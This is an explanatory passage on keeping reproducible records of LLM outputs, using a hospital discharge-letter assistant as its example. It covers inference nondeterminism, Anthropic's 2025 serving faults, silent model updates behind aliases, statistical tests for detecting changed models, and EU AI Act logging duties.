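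The company's fix makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, software might normally split a sum of 1,000 numbers into two, four or eight parts, depending on how busy the chip is. The fixed version always uses parts of 256 numbers, with a smaller one at the end. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds, up from 26.

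LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a program that runs language models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM, a similar program, also uses the approach, but criticises it for slowing the server. In one test, a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower method and cut the server's output by 56%.

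The batching fix doesn't cover every cause. *BlockLock* (2026) ran a small model on one request at a time, with sampling off and the same prompt, and still found variation. For part of the calculation, the software had automatically selected a routine that did not give repeatable results, though the experiment did not establish which step in the routine was responsible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs can also change answers, especially in models that reason at length, where an early difference can alter everything that follows. Hardware therefore belongs in the record. A seed alone is not enough because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls only the sampling.

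Failing to reproduce an error is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose the assistant writes the tenfold dose in eight of every 1,000 runs on the same record. Five reruns would have only a 4% chance of reproducing the error, and the hospital would need about 370 for a 95% chance. A saved draft would show whether the assistant wrote that dose.

### Three faults that degraded Claude

In August and early September 2025, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. The company explained the faults in unusual detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

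Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. By late August, the reports had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation, which found three overlapping faults:

| Began | What went wrong | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | 4 September |
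| 25 August | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips made unlikely tokens probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | 4 September |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent more of them to the wrong type of server. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

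A workaround hid the third fault until August 2025. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they removed it when they believed they had fixed the cause. The deeper fault was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

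Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and canary releases. These checks missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still pass a test. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The cause was hard to trace partly because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and through several cloud services, and each fault had different symptoms and rates on different platforms. Some users complained while others saw nothing wrong. Engineers had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately suspect that day's routine change. Privacy controls also limited their access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as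 feedback.

Recording which type of server produced each answer could make a routing fault much easier to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10% of answers normally fail some test, but 20% fail if they come from the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.08%. At the error rate and power used earlier for testing updates, the company would need about 1.7 million graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it to detect the rise. If each record included the type of server, about 155 graded answers from each type would be enough.

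Anthropic corrected the routing for the first change and undid the second and third. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it declared the incident resolved on 17 September. It promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It also denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

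### Knowing which model a supplier is running

None of these faults involved a planned change to Claude's parameters, so a customer who had recorded only the model's name would have seen no difference in their records. Many customers can't rely even on the name, because they use an *alias*, which the supplier redirects to newer models as it releases them. A *fixed name*, or snapshot, should always refer to the same model.

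Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, describe how one alias, "deepseek-chat", stayed the same for 19 months while the Chinese company DeepSeek changed the model behind it across ten documented releases. They examined the public documents and services of nine model suppliers and found that:

- all nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names;
- five documented a name that customers could use to stay on one snapshot;
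- two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently referred to;
- eight published release notes, but only two of the nine marked changes relevant to safety;
- none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety evaluation.

One person scored the suppliers, and a colleague then checked the evidence. The survey covers only what suppliers make public, so their internal records may be much better.

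Replicate, a company that hosts models for others, identifies each version of a model by a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers who record the fingerprint can later check that a version is identical to the one they tested.

A fixed model name also stops working once the host retires that model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A hospital using the model could gain time by moving to Amazon's service, but should first repeat its tests there, because hosts can differ in how they run the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure adds content filters that OpenAI's own service lacks, and that only one of seven hosts disclosed how far it had rounded each model's parameters to save memory. The hospital should therefore record the host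 and the retirement date along with the model's name, and start testing a replacement long before that date.

To make silent changes visible, Abraham and Bucknall propose that suppliers log within a fixed period any change to prompts, filters, retrieval or other components, update their documentation when answers drift past a threshold, and evaluate the system again after a large change in its abilities or refusals. They acknowledge that suppliers might tune their systems to the tests that trigger these duties. According to Covington, the FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls device manufacturers could use to detect and handle suppliers' updates.

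### Testing whether the model has changed

A customer can also check for itself by sending the same reference questions at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) suggests counting how often the type of outcome changes:

D = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests in the set

Suppose the discharge-letter assistant can either draft a letter or pass the case to a doctor. If 15 of 500 stored cases switch from one to the other, D is 3%. The changes may be improvements, so someone has to look at them. D also stays the same if the assistant still drafts a letter but now gives the wrong dose, so the hospital has to grade the letters too.

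*Test Before You Deploy* recommends an automatic gate that blocks a new model until it passes the customer's tests. This works if the customer decides when to switch. If a supplier changes the model behind an alias, the new version is in use before the customer can test it, so the customer can only restrict or stop its own product.

**Comparing samples of answers.** Early research on changing services, from 2023, compared announced versions of ChatGPT. Unannounced changes are harder to detect because answers vary even when the model stays the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of answers. The customer collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and as many from a reference copy of the model. The test lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where they match. If answers from the same source match more closely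 than answers from different sources, the models probably differ. Shuffling the answers between the two sources many times shows how large a gap could arise by chance.

In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models as different from the versions Meta had released. If the supplier keeps a model's parameters secret, the customer has no reference copy but can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

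*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that differences in the software running a model can cause a test to flag a service even when the model is the same. For smaller models, the test usually detected a version with rounded parameters less than 20% of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reduces the number of requests by taking only one answer per prompt from the service and ranking it among many from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

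**Tracking probabilities.** Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and looked for shifts in the average probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per service every 14 months, and 34 of these were to models with public parameters. They also asked some suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

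This method can detect a change as small as one step of extra training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for comparing answers. But the method needs a service to report probabilities, and only 23% of the services that the team could reach through one large gateway did so.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes in a model from its answers alone. The method searches for prompts on which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, partly because of the rounding differences described above. Even a tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

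Monitoring 53 services for 23 days revealed lasting changes in eight. One change matched a host's public change log, which showed that the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The others had no direct confirmation, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

These methods detect that something has changed, but they don't show what changed or whether it matters to patients. A hospital could run one of the cheap tests every day and rerun its graded set of discharge letters whenever the test detects a change. It should also rerun the set on a schedule, because a test that checks only the first token could miss a fault that appears later in an answer.

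The hospital should also check its contract before testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms that banned benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these records compulsory. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it.

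Providers and the organisations that use their systems must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Providers must also keep the technical documentation, which includes test reports, for ten years after the system goes on sale.

The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the company has to work out what to record. A log of times and errors might help detect a fault but not contain enough information to reproduce an output.

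Keeping logs for six months is also not long enough to trace some kinds of harm. Kelly and colleagues' breast screening study had a 39-month follow-up. Over a period that long, a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would not know, for most scans, which version had read them.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission's proposal to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 became law in 2026.

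### Keeping records without keeping everything

A complete record of a discharge letter contains the patient's diagnosis, medicines and history. Keeping more of this information exposes more of it to an intruder or a curious employee. The EU's data protection law also requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. But restricting access can hinder debugging, as it did at Anthropic, where engineers could not examine many of the conversations that might have helped them reproduce the faults.

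The hospital can reduce this conflict by storing different items for different periods. Version names, code, settings and hardware details contain no patient information, so the hospital can keep them for years. It can store each old edition of the guidelines once and record only which edition the assistant used. The sensitive items are mainly the prompt, the assistant's saved notes, the draft and the final letter. The hospital already has to keep the final letter, and often the facts in the prompt, in the patient's medical record, so its log can point to them there instead of copying them.

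A pointer works only if the original doesn't change. If a doctor corrects the patient's list of medicines the next day, rerunning the assistant on the corrected list won't explain yesterday's letter. So the medical record has to keep its earlier versions, or the hospital has to save the prompt separately for a limited time. A fingerprint of the prompt could later confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but the hospital couldn't use it to recreate a deleted prompt.

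The hospital can also limit who opens the sensitive part. An investigator could start with the version and hardware fields for all patients, then ask for permission to read only the letters that share the suspected fault. The system would record each access. If the hospital has deleted the prompts, it cannot rerun those letters, but it can still find the patients and check their doses if it kept a patient number with each version name.
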